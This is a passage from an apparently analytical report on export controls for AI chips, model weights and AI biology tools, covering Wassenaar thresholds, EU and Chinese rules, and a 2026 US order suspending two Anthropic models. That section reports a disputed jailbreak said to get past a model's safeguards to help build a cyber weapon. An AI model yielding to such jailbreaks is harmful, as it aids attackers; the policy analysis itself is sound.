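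One member's refusal to allow a sale does not bind the others. If a second member approves essentially the same sale of a sensitive item, it is supposed to inform the others within about two months. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have promised more, agreeing to consult the government that refused before they approve such a sale.

These duties apply only to listed items. Without an entry for AI chips, a government that refuses to license a chip shipment under its national rules does not have to warn the other members about the buyer. The chips might still come up informally, because members also discuss their licensing and enforcement experience in general terms.

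### Adjusted Peak Performance

The main computer entry, numbered 4.A.3, covers digital computers with an "Adjusted Peak Performance" (APP) of more than 70 weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second on floating-point numbers, the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. To find the APP, the exporter takes the number of 64-bit additions and multiplications that each processor can perform in one cycle and divides it by the length of the cycle. This gives the processor's rate, *R*. The exporter multiplies each rate by a weight, *W*, and adds up the results:

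APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. A computer with two ordinary processors that can each perform 50 trillion 64-bit operations per second has an APP of 0.3 × 50 + 0.3 × 50, or 30, which is well below the limit. A computer with two vector processors of the same speed would score 90 and need a licence.

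The limit of 70 comes from the December 2022 edition of the Wassenaar Arrangement's list. The same edition sets a lower limit of 24 for software and technology used to develop or produce computers, so a company may need a licence to export a computer's design even if it can export the computer itself without one. The current edition dates from December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. The chair's public summary of that year's changes does not mention computers. The hardware limit was previously 0.75 and later 29, and members have to keep raising it as ordinary computers get faster.

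APP also does not measure most of what makes a modern data centre powerful. Exporters add together the performance of processors only if those processors share memory through hardware, not if they are connected over a local network. Ten thousand servers on one network therefore score no higher than one server. The list does cover some equipment for linking computers at more than 2 gigabytes per second per link, but it exempts network controllers and passive connections.

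### One H200 under two formulas

The American chip rules, as mentioned earlier, rely on total processing performance (TPP). A draft entry in *Technical Proposals*, an annex on a Latvian government website that sets out controls beyond those the arrangement has agreed, uses the same measure and explains the calculation:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Manufacturers usually advertise the doubled figure, so an exporter can just multiply it by the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Some chips run faster on data that contains many zeros, but the draft excludes that faster rate from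 the calculation.

The H200, the Nvidia chip from the earlier licence application, can perform 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. Nvidia's specifications put its peak rate for 64-bit numbers at 67 trillion. The table applies both formulas to a computer with one H200 and leaves out the computer's other processors, which would add little.

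| | Adjusted Peak Performance | Total processing performance |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic counted | 64-bit or longer | Any length, taking the highest result |
| Calculation | 67 × 0.9 or 67 × 0.3 | 989.5 × 16 |
| Score | About 60 or 20 | About 15,800 |
| Threshold | Over 70 (Wassenaar) | 4,800 (United States); 6,000 (draft entry) |
| Score without any 64-bit circuits | 0 | About 15,800 |

The computer has two APP scores because it is debatable whether an H200 meets the list's definition of a vector processor, which requires, among other things, at least eight registers that each hold 64 numbers. Both scores are below the hardware limit of 70. Under the American formula, the H200 scores more than three times the threshold.

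The gap arises because the two formulas measure different kinds of work. Simulating the weather or an explosion takes a long series of calculations in which small rounding errors can accumulate, so scientists often need 64-bit numbers. Training a neural network also takes many multiplications, but they can usually be less precise. Designers of AI chips therefore fill most of the chip with smaller, faster circuits for numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The H200 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, and APP counts only the slower rate.

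A manufacturer could even lower a chip's APP without making it worse for AI. The formula gives a score of zero to any processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers. If Nvidia removed the H200's 64-bit circuits, the chip would be useless for many simulations but could still train chatbots.

TPP avoids this by multiplying the rate by the bit length. A chip that can do 375 trillion operations per second at 16 bits can often do about 750 trillion at 8 bits, and both give a TPP of 6,000. *Technical Proposals* gives the 8-bit figure correctly but says that 300 trillion operations at 16 bits would also reach 6,000. That rate gives only 4,800, the American threshold. The drafters probably adapted an American text and forgot to update one of its examples.

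The existing entry may still cover some AI hardware. Eight H200s in one server would score at least 160 if they share memory in the way the list requires. A related entry covers electronic assemblies specially designed to combine processors into a machine above the limit, and an official might apply it to a module that Nvidia sells for such servers. But these results depend on how engineers connect the chips and on the 64-bit circuits that AI needs least, so an exporter could not rely on them to tell a powerful AI chip from a weak one.

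TPP is also an imperfect measure because it is a theoretical peak and does not show how quickly a chip can fetch data from its memory, which often limits how fast it can run a trained model. Under the American licensing policy of January 2026, chips for China therefore qualify for case-by-case review only if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within the limits, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at 20,800, and has a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security named both chips as examples in the rule, so it presumably chose the limits with them in mind.

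### "Neural computers" are not AI models

None of the list's computer entries mentions AI models or model weights. The closest is entry 4.A.4, which covers "neural computers" and contains the word "weights". It describes devices that imitate neurons and whose hardware can change the strength and number of the connections between many small computing elements. An ordinary AI chip instead stores a model's weights as numbers in memory and changes them by running software, so the same chip could also be used for graphics.

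The electronics category also has an entry that consists only of the words "neural network integrated circuits", with no speed threshold. An official could read it as covering every chip designed for AI, including those in phones, or only the unusual chips whose circuits imitate neurons. *Technical Proposals* would replace this entry with the TPP threshold, which would be a clear improvement for both exporters and officials.

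The software entries for computers cover programs specially designed to develop or produce listed computers, and tools for creating or controlling intrusion software. A model that a manufacturer had fine-tuned to design supercomputers might fall under the first kind, for the same reasons as the winding-machine model discussed earlier, but a general chatbot probably would not.

Trained AI models would remain unlisted even if the members adopted everything in *Technical Proposals*. The annex's twenty items, fifteen of them in electronics, include lithography machines, etching equipment and quantum computers. The annex would extend controls to some knowledge about AI hardware, because it adds matching software and technology controls for each item. A licence would be required for the circuit designs of a listed chip, but not for the weights of a chatbot trained on it.

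### What Russia has blocked

Deliberations are confidential, so the evidence on vetoes comes from officials and researchers outside the meeting room. SIPRI attributes the failure to agree on "several control list additions" to a Russian veto. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reports that in May 2024 Valdis Dombrovskis, then the European Commission's top trade official, said Russia was blocking the formal adoption of controls that members had agreed on at the multilateral level. This suggests that some proposals had broad support and that technical objections were not the main problem.

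The items Russia blocked are harder to establish. NTI records that members did not agree on controls for quantum computing, and that by the 2024 plenary some were controlling it nationally. Several allies have also introduced parallel controls on semiconductors. *Technical Proposals* is probably a good guide to the other disputed items, although it does not identify who opposed them. It seems to date from around 2025, since it would mark the old entry on neural network circuits as unused from that year. AI chips are therefore likely to be among the blocked proposals, but no public record of the arrangement confirms this.

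The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research centre, argues in *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* that Russia values membership as a mark of international status. CSIS also argues, as summarised in WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), that Russia wants to keep the arrangement from turning against it and to stop proposals that could harm its interests. Russia's veto mainly denies the other members a common rule. It does not give Russia access to Western chips, since every government can still refuse to sell them.

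They have continued to agree on less contentious changes:

- In 2022 members added controls on technology for supersonic flight and submarine propulsion.
- In 2023 they clarified entries on optical sensors, rocket propulsion and encryption.
- In 2024 they updated controls on intrusion software and on systems for monitoring internet traffic.
- In December 2025 they revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites.

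At the December 2025 meeting, members also removed controls on some temperature sensors and underwater vision and lighting systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. These changes show that the arrangement can still maintain its list. However, SIPRI calls the updates incremental, and they mostly concern products that members have controlled for years, so they are little help with a technology as new as AI chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), which reports the changes, does not mention AI.

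The war has also complicated routine business. According to SIPRI, the regimes Russia belongs to struggled in 2023 to agree on plenary statements and on who would chair them. Wassenaar has still rotated its chair, from India in 2023 to Italy, Japan and, in 2026, South Korea.

South Korea was due to chair the next plenary in Vienna in December 2026, when members planned to mark the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary. No outcome had been made public by 5 December. If Russia has not changed its position, the plenary is unlikely to add an entry for AI chips to the control list.

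### Expelling Russia, voting by majority or starting again

Most members regard Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a breach of the arrangement's principles, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*. Members are supposed to prevent transfers that contribute to destabilising military build-ups, so there is a reasonable case that Russia no longer meets the conditions for membership. But expulsion would itself need consensus, and CSIS points out that Russia would not vote for its own removal and has no intention of leaving.

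Majority voting has the same problem, since Russia would have to agree to give up its veto. Other members might also hesitate, because the United States could lose a vote on relaxing a control it considers essential, and smaller states could be pressured to control products their own companies sell. The majority also could not compel a government that lost the vote to change its law, because the arrangement is voluntary. Consensus is slow, but a government that has agreed to an entry is more likely to enforce it.

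The remaining option is to replace the arrangement. In January 2024, American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", either by excluding Russia or by continuing without it. COCOM is a precedent. After it closed in March 1994, its members kept applying their restrictions until they agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 1995.

COCOM's members, however, were mostly allies with a common adversary. Wassenaar also includes India, Mexico and South Africa, which might not join a body created to exclude Russia. Without them, the successor could probably agree on AI chips more quickly, but it would look more like a Western club, which would strengthen China's complaints about export controls.

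A successor could also weaken a standard used well beyond the membership. Molnár, the head of the secretariat, describes the lists as "a public good" that any country may use, and the arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's control list uses the same limit of 24 for software to develop or produce computers, although Hong Kong is not a participant. The United Arab Emirates, another non-participant, refers to Wassenaar in its *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Schedule of Goods Subject to Control* (2025).

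With two competing lists, these governments would have to choose. Some would probably keep the old one, especially if copying the new one looked like taking sides. Companies would then have to classify the same product twice, and a buyer could look for a country that had adopted the weaker entry. Hong Kong and the Emirates are major trading centres, so their choices would affect chips that pass through several countries.

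It is therefore probably better to keep the arrangement for the entries on which members still agree and to control AI chips in parallel. Like-minded states have already begun to do this. *Technical Proposals* uses Wassenaar's numbering and definitions, so governments can add the new entries to their existing lists, and Wassenaar members could adopt them later with few changes. SIPRI found no significant attempt to dismantle the existing regimes in 2025, which suggests that many governments also want to keep them.

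But parallel controls lose some of the benefit of a common list if governments set different thresholds. A chip with a TPP of 5,000 exceeds the American threshold but not the one in *Technical Proposals*. A company could therefore need a licence to ship it from California but not from a country that had adopted the proposed entry, unless American re-export rules or a catch-all control also applied there.

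## Controls that states adopt outside the consensus bodies

When Russia vetoes a new entry in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the governments that supported it can still put the same text into their own laws. They often also make it easier to ship the item to one another, so most of the licensing work concerns sales to other countries. Such plurilateral controls need no treaty or secretariat, and governments have used them mainly for quantum technology, chips and chipmaking equipment. Governments have had no common text to copy for AI models, and the United States and China have each made rules alone.

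### One cleaning machine in four legal systems

In July 2023 Japan, home to several leading manufacturers of chipmaking equipment, added 23 types of that equipment to its export control list. They include machines that clean silicon wafers one at a time and treat the surface before drying it. Chipmakers wash wafers many times during production because a stray particle can ruin a circuit, and they use these machines for the finest circuits, where the surface treatment keeps tiny structures from collapsing as the liquid evaporates. Japan's rule does not single out China, but exporters need an individual licence for every destination except 42 friendly countries and territories, for which they can use simplified procedures.

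The United States listed similar machines that October and was more open about its target, since it required licences for exports to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The EU followed three years later. *Check your material master*, a guide from the customs software company AEB, places equipment for cleaning single wafers under entry 3B501 of the list that took effect on 20 November 2026. Until then, a European manufacturer needed a licence only if its own government controlled the equipment or a catch-all control applied.

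Britain has kept its own list since leaving the EU. It planned to match the EU's 2025 additions, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced further proposed changes on 23 October. If these follow the latest EU update, Britain will probably be the last of the four to list the machines. Northern Ireland is an exception, because the EU's dual-use regulation still applies there.

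AI chips took even longer: the United States added them to its control list in October 2022, and the EU followed four years later. The EU's 2026 update covers chips with "one or more digital processing units", according to The Brussels Times, a phrase the American entry has used since 2023. The EU wording probably comes from the same shared draft as *Technical Proposals*. An H200 easily exceeds the threshold in that paper.

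Governments ease licensing among themselves in different ways. In September 2024 the United States created a licence exception called "Implemented Export Controls". It lets exporters ship certain items, including quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, without applying for a licence if the destination has adopted equivalent controls. This gives other governments a commercial reason to copy the American text. The EU's general authorisations cover exports of many listed items to a few close partners. A German company could normally use one to send a cleaning machine to Japan, but would need an individual licence to send it to Vietnam. Partners can lose this treatment, as Russia did in May 2022.

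### How the EU lists what Russia has vetoed

The European Commission updates the EU list through delegated acts, which are regulations it adopts itself. They take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within two months. The main limit on this power is that changes must conform with the "obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted as members of the export control regimes, according to text quoted on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles.

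For years, the European Commission updated the EU control list by copying what the regimes had agreed. In a January 2024 white paper, it suggested also adding items that most members of a regime supported but a few had blocked. EU governments that belong to Wassenaar then committed to controlling additional items uniformly, and the European Commission (2025) relied on these commitments, which were notified on 23 May 2025. The items were never added to the Wassenaar list.

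The Commission adopted the resulting update on 8 September 2025, and it entered into force on 15 November. According to Hogan Lovells, it was the first update to include items not agreed in a regime. These items have their own "500 series" numbers so that exporters can tell them apart from entries agreed in a regime. The computing entries included field-programmable logic devices, which are chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure. Other entries covered chipmaking equipment, quantum technology, high-temperature coatings, 3D printing and some laboratory tools.

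The second update, Regulation 2026/2288, which the Commission announced on 14 September 2026, extended the series to more chipmaking equipment. According to AEB, the additions include equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography and for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium. The update also added power switches, rotary encoders and more integrated circuits to entry 3A501, which covers electronic components. The same regulation incorporated changes that Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed in 2025, so exporters now find both consensus and non-consensus controls in one document.

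The legal basis is clever but open to challenge. A company that needs a licence for a 500-series item could argue that Wassenaar membership creates commitments only when the arrangement adopts a control. The Commission can reply that a state may accept a further commitment as a Wassenaar member, even if Russia does not join it. That reply is harder to apply to Cyprus, an EU member that is bound by the regulation but does not belong to Wassenaar. The political basis looks firmer. According to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, EU member states had endorsed the additional controls, and the Council could have stopped them.

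The power was due to expire on 9 September 2026, five years after it began. The Commission was supposed to report on its use at least nine months before then. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) is dated 24 July, more than seven months late. In it, the Commission asked for a tacit five-year extension. The Commission announced its next update five days after the original period ended, so the extension appears to have gone through.

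An EU member state can put an item on its national control list without waiting for wider agreement. The Commission publishes these lists together, most recently in July 2026, and other member states may then require licences for the same items, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. Because they don't have to, a product can need a licence when exported from the Netherlands but not from Germany.

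### An American rule for model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first attempt to give AI models an entry of their own. To see whether a model passes the rule's threshold of 10^26 training operations, developers can use a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the threshold. With half the data, it would be well under. A developer therefore knows before training begins whether the finished model will need a licence. This is an advantage over the "required" and "specially designed" tests.

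However, the formula measures how much work went into a model rather than what the model can do. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve models through more efficient algorithms and better design, without using much more computing power. Over time, a fixed threshold would miss more of the models the rule was meant to control.

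The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open ones, since a foreign buyer could download something better. Each powerful open release would therefore have reduced what the rule covered. The rule also gave developers an incentive to publish their models' weights, which would have freed them from the licence requirement but put the weights beyond anyone's control. Most companies with a valuable closed model would have had strong commercial reasons not to do this.

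Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* said that companies should prepare for the rule because enough of it would probably survive the change of president. In May 2025 the Commerce Department instead announced that it would withdraw and replace the rule, saying that it "would have stifled American innovation". Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested that the replacement might be a stricter worldwide licensing system or narrower controls on smuggling hotspots, such as those in Southeast Asia. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is closer to the second option, but it concerns chips, not model weights.

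### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026, the Commerce Department decided that two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were dangerous. It had no entry for model weights to rely on, so it used an "is informed" letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. The company withdrew both models that evening but left its other models running.

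The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated one on Fable 5, and that it could make a cyber weapon work. According to Sacks, whom Rozenshtein quotes, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic replied that the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. Neither side published enough evidence to settle the dispute.

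The legal basis was also weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the military-intelligence rule Commerce cited covers only a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter also applied to people from countries not on the list, such as a Canadian accountant. The letter did not specify which military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent.

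Commerce's best argument for treating access as a release is probably distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of doing this. In response, the essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, but giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version is not a deemed export. Commerce could reply that distillation is easier and more common, but that would justify limits on mass querying, not on every foreign user who asks a question.

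Sanctions law would have been no better. It already covers some cloud services for Russia, but it bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers. Legion Legaltech, a company that sued the government on 23 June, makes a similar argument. The courts may never rule on this, because Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later.

The trusted partners that regained access to Mythos 5 in late June were a small group of American cybersecurity firms. According to Fortune (2026), senior executives, including Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, were meeting at the time with officials, who said they would lift the restrictions once their concerns had been met. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had agreed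 to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls.

Allied governments preferred access to confrontation. Euronews (2026) reported that the European Commission's spokesperson acknowledged both the models' benefits and the serious cybersecurity concerns they raised. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron of France used the G7 summit at Evian to explore access through "trusted partners". Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". *Dependence Day?*, a note by the French AI and Digital Council, described the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal and called for more European autonomy.

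American companies had their own objections to the order. More than 170 technology executives warned in an open letter that it deprived cybersecurity teams of their strongest tools, as DW reported. An industry source told Axios that foreign customers would now find it harder to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, makes the same point about an administration that had promised to promote AI exports. This is plausible, but it is a forecast, and some of the people making it sell AI. A foreign customer, such as a bank in Frankfurt, might well sign a contract with a second supplier without cancelling its first.

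### A licensing system without published rules

The order came in the same month as Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI had received no such letter, but it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the result is licensing in practice and the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

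That description is fair for the few companies with frontier models, which know that if they refuse, they could receive a letter the same afternoon. But applicants in an ordinary licensing system at least know what it covers. By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists what this left unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with other governments. The last point matters a great deal to allies, because a rule against sharing unreleased models could stop work like that of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

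### China's controls on algorithms

China restricted the export of some algorithms more than four years before the American rule on weights. In August 2020 its commerce and science ministries revised a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely. They added systems that recommend content by analysing users' data, as well as several methods for processing speech and text. The American government was then pressing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business. A buyer would have wanted the recommendation algorithm, so the revision gave the Chinese government a say in the sale.

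A Chinese company that wants to transfer a restricted technology to a foreign buyer first applies to the provincial commerce authorities. If they approve the proposal, the company receives a letter of intent and may begin substantive negotiations with the buyer. Once the two sides have signed a contract, the company applies for a licence, and the contract has no effect until it receives one.

This works for a negotiated sale but is poorly suited to open-weight models, which have no particular buyer and no contract to review. Chinese developers have continued to publish such models.

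A separate law covers dual-use items, which China defines as goods, technologies or services. The word "services" could help Chinese officials argue more easily than American ones that the law covers remote access to a model. The law also applies to foreigners. When the commerce ministry banned dual-use exports to 14 EU companies and other organisations on 24 July 2026, it also forbade anyone abroad to pass them items originating in China, as Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) reports.

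| | US rule on weights | US order to Anthropic | China's technology catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | 12 June 2026 | AI entries added August 2020 |
| What it covers | Closed weights above 10^26 training operations | Two named models, including access to them | Recommendation algorithms and some speech and text technology |
| Form | Published regulation | Letter to one company | Published catalogue |
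| Open weights | Exempt | Not relevant, as both models are closed | No specific rule |
| Outcome | Never enforced | Lifted after 18 days | Still in use |

### Smuggled chips, rented chips and free models

Nobody knows how many controlled chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide for readers to rely on any single figure.

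Still, by a rough calculation, 140,000 chips each running at 40% of the H200's peak speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second would together perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned American rule, in about three weeks. But smuggled chips end up with many buyers, who must find their own networking equipment and repairs. A group with 760 H200s would need more than ten years to do the same training, though it could fine-tune an existing model or run one for many users much sooner.

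Renting chips abroad avoids customs. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding data to train a model in a rented data centre. The engineers needed to bring home only the finished weights. The American remote-access rule is meant for such cases, but it depends on the data centre discovering that a customer with a local address has its headquarters in China. A customer could also try to stay below the rule's threshold by splitting its work among several data centres.

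Supporters of the chip controls don't expect them to stop China entirely. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, argues that they "delay and degrade" its ability to train frontier models and give the United States time to expand allied supply. Chatham House agrees that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but observes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models. These claims are compatible, because DeepSeek's success is little evidence of how much better its models would have been with unlimited chips. The shortage may even have prompted the company's search for efficiency.

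Open-weight models are a more serious problem for controls on models than for controls on chips, because foreign customers can download a Chinese model instead of a restricted American one. An article on Just Security about technological power concludes that controls can still impose costs and delays, particularly for advanced chipmaking equipment, but can no longer determine which country leads in AI. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious chokepoint, since anyone can copy a file but serving a large model to millions of people takes thousands of chips.

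Some American officials have considered restricting Chinese AI models within the United States, which would not be an export control. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models.

### Speed and its costs

A state can act quickly alone. The US Commerce Department cut off two models in an evening, whereas a Wassenaar proposal would have needed the consent of 42 governments. Acting in parallel can take years, as it did with the Japanese and European rules on cleaning machines, which came three years apart, but it is still faster than waiting for Russia to change its position.

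During such a gap the companies in the stricter country lose sales, and the buyer may get the machine anyway. This is the best argument for agreeing on a text early, even if some governments need years to adopt it. The case for matching American policy on individual sales is weaker, because two countries can list the same machine and still disagree about who should receive it. In late November 2026 the EU told Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

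The 500 series also lacks some of the legitimacy that comes with consensus. India, Mexico and South Africa can speak and vote on a Wassenaar entry, but they have no formal role in writing an EU regulation that may affect their companies. They can at least see the threshold in a published entry and copy it if they wish, which they cannot do with a confidential letter to one company.

Retaliation is the easiest drawback to document. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons, though it later suspended the ban. China's measures of July 2026 used the same method, but in response to EU sanctions over Russia rather than chip controls. The EU had listed 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong, and China listed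 14 European ones in return, including the arms maker Rheinmetall and III-V Lab, a French laboratory that develops semiconductors.

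## The Australia Group and AI tools for biology and chemistry

Since 2021 the Australia Group has controlled some software that designs genes, which makes its lists the closest precedent for controlling AI in biology. The control covers only software designed for certain DNA-making machines, so it excludes most AI design tools. Russia and China are not members and so cannot veto a broader control, but the members have not adopted one.

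### Five lists

The Australia Group began after United Nations investigators looking into chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war found that some of the chemicals and equipment had come from Western countries. Members extended its scope to biological weapons in 1991. They now keep five lists, according to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025). The lists cover chemical weapons precursors, equipment for chemical plants, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens.

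Most entries on the Australia Group's control lists describe physical things. Under the *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026), a reactor vessel needs a licence if it holds between 100 and 20,000 litres and every surface that touches the chemicals is made of a listed material, such as glass or titanium. The *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) covers named organisms, whether natural or synthetic. It also covers DNA that codes for a listed toxin or for certain genes of listed organisms. A company therefore needs a licence to export such DNA even if an AI model designed it.

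The rules on technology cover anything "directly associated with" a listed agent, precursor or piece of equipment, with the usual exemptions for published information and basic research. The rules on software are much narrower. Software needs a licence only where an entry mentions it, and the chemical equipment list mentions it once, for toxic gas monitors. There is no general clause for software specially designed to develop a listed item, like the one that would cover the winding-machine model discussed earlier. A model fine-tuned to design listed reactor vessels would therefore not be controlled as software, though its weights might be controlled as technology if they contained unpublished designs.

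### What happens after a refusal

Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a government should refuse a licence if it judges that the buyer intends the item for a chemical or biological weapon, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Another member may then approve an "essentially identical" export only after consulting the government that refused. An export is essentially identical if it involves the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with similar specifications for the same recipient. The definition does not mention software or technology, so officials would have to decide for themselves whether two design programs are essentially identical.

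This "no undercut" policy does not apply to refusals under catch-all controls. That is a serious gap for AI tools, because most are unlisted, so a government could usually stop a transfer only through a catch-all. For example, Canada might block the transfer of a protein-design model after learning that a foreign institute wanted it for a weapons programme. The guidelines encourage Canada to share this information, but Japan would have no duty to consult Canada before letting a Japanese company supply the institute with a similar model.

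### How DNA software got onto the list

DNA synthesisers build strands of DNA from a sequence stored on a computer, and assemblers join strands into longer ones. The machines were already on the list when the US government reviewed their software under a 2018 law on emerging technologies. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that someone could use the software to make pathogens or toxins without first acquiring a controlled organism or its genes. On 6 November 2020, it proposed a control on the software, and four respondents commented.

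One respondent objected to the words "capable of" in the proposed entry because software might need a licence for a function unrelated to its main purpose, which the exporter might not know about. The bureau replied that a control limited to software designed for making pathogens and toxins would have been "far too narrow". Another respondent supported the control partly because manufacturers can build safety screening into the software, and free access to the software would make tampering easier.

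Members accepted the entry provisionally at a virtual meeting in May 2021. They then used a silence procedure, which adopts a measure unless a member objects by a set date. The decision became final on 6 August, according to BIS, and entered US law on 5 October, eleven months after the proposal. National adoption can take much longer. BIS's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (December 2024) included changes that members had agreed in Rome in February 2023.

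### Which AI tools the entry covers

The software entry in the October 2025 edition of the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* covers only software that was designed for a listed synthesiser or assembler and is also "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". A functional genetic element is a stretch of DNA that does something in a cell, such as a gene that codes for a protein.

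Members have kept this wording but widened the entry for the machines. An Australia Group list from 2022 covered machines designed to make continuous strands of more than 1.5 kilobases (1,500 of the units that make up DNA) with an error rate below 5%. Members have since lowered the threshold to 0.5 kilobases and dropped the condition on errors. This also extended the software control, which applies to software for the listed machines.

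If a manufacturer sells a listed synthesiser with an AI assistant that designs a gene and then runs the machine to make it, the assistant meets both conditions, even though part of it is a neural network. A protein-design model that only produces a sequence fails the first condition because its developer did not design it for a listed machine. It arguably also fails the second because it does not build anything. A general chatbot falls outside the entry for the same reasons.

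AI agents are harder to classify. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the capability of a biological AI system also depends on its "agentic scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan, use other tools and act on the results. A company might write a connector that lets a general model operate a listed synthesiser. The connector is designed for the machine but may be unable to design a gene. That ability lies in the model, which has no particular link to the machine. Officials could reasonably treat the two as one product if the company sells them together, but the entry does not settle the question.

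A design tool not covered by the software entry may still be controlled as technology. As with nuclear items, the test is "directly associated with" rather than the stricter "required". Model weights trained on a laboratory's unpublished work with a listed virus could plausibly meet that test. A model trained only on public databases would be much harder to control this way.

### Three plenaries that discussed AI

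The Australia Group has discussed AI at its annual plenary since at least June 2024, when members also discussed DNA synthesis (Export Compliance Daily, *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists, Talks Enforcement*, 2024). At the July 2025 plenary in Sydney, participants discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group, 2025). The Australia Group chair's statement on the Paris meeting of 8 to 12 June 2026 used almost the same words.

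Both statements also mention the importance of enforcement and of effective controls on intangible transfers. Licensing and enforcement officials exchanged case studies in Paris, but the statement does not describe any of them or announce a new rule on downloads or remote access.

Members updated their lists in 2026, though apparently not because of AI. The March 2026 pathogen list dropped one virus. The group published an updated chemical equipment list on 17 June, according to Chaudfontaine Newsletter's *Issue #63* (2026). The chair's statement does not link any of the updates to AI, and neither the October 2025 biological equipment list nor the 12 March 2026 chemical equipment list has an entry for AI models.

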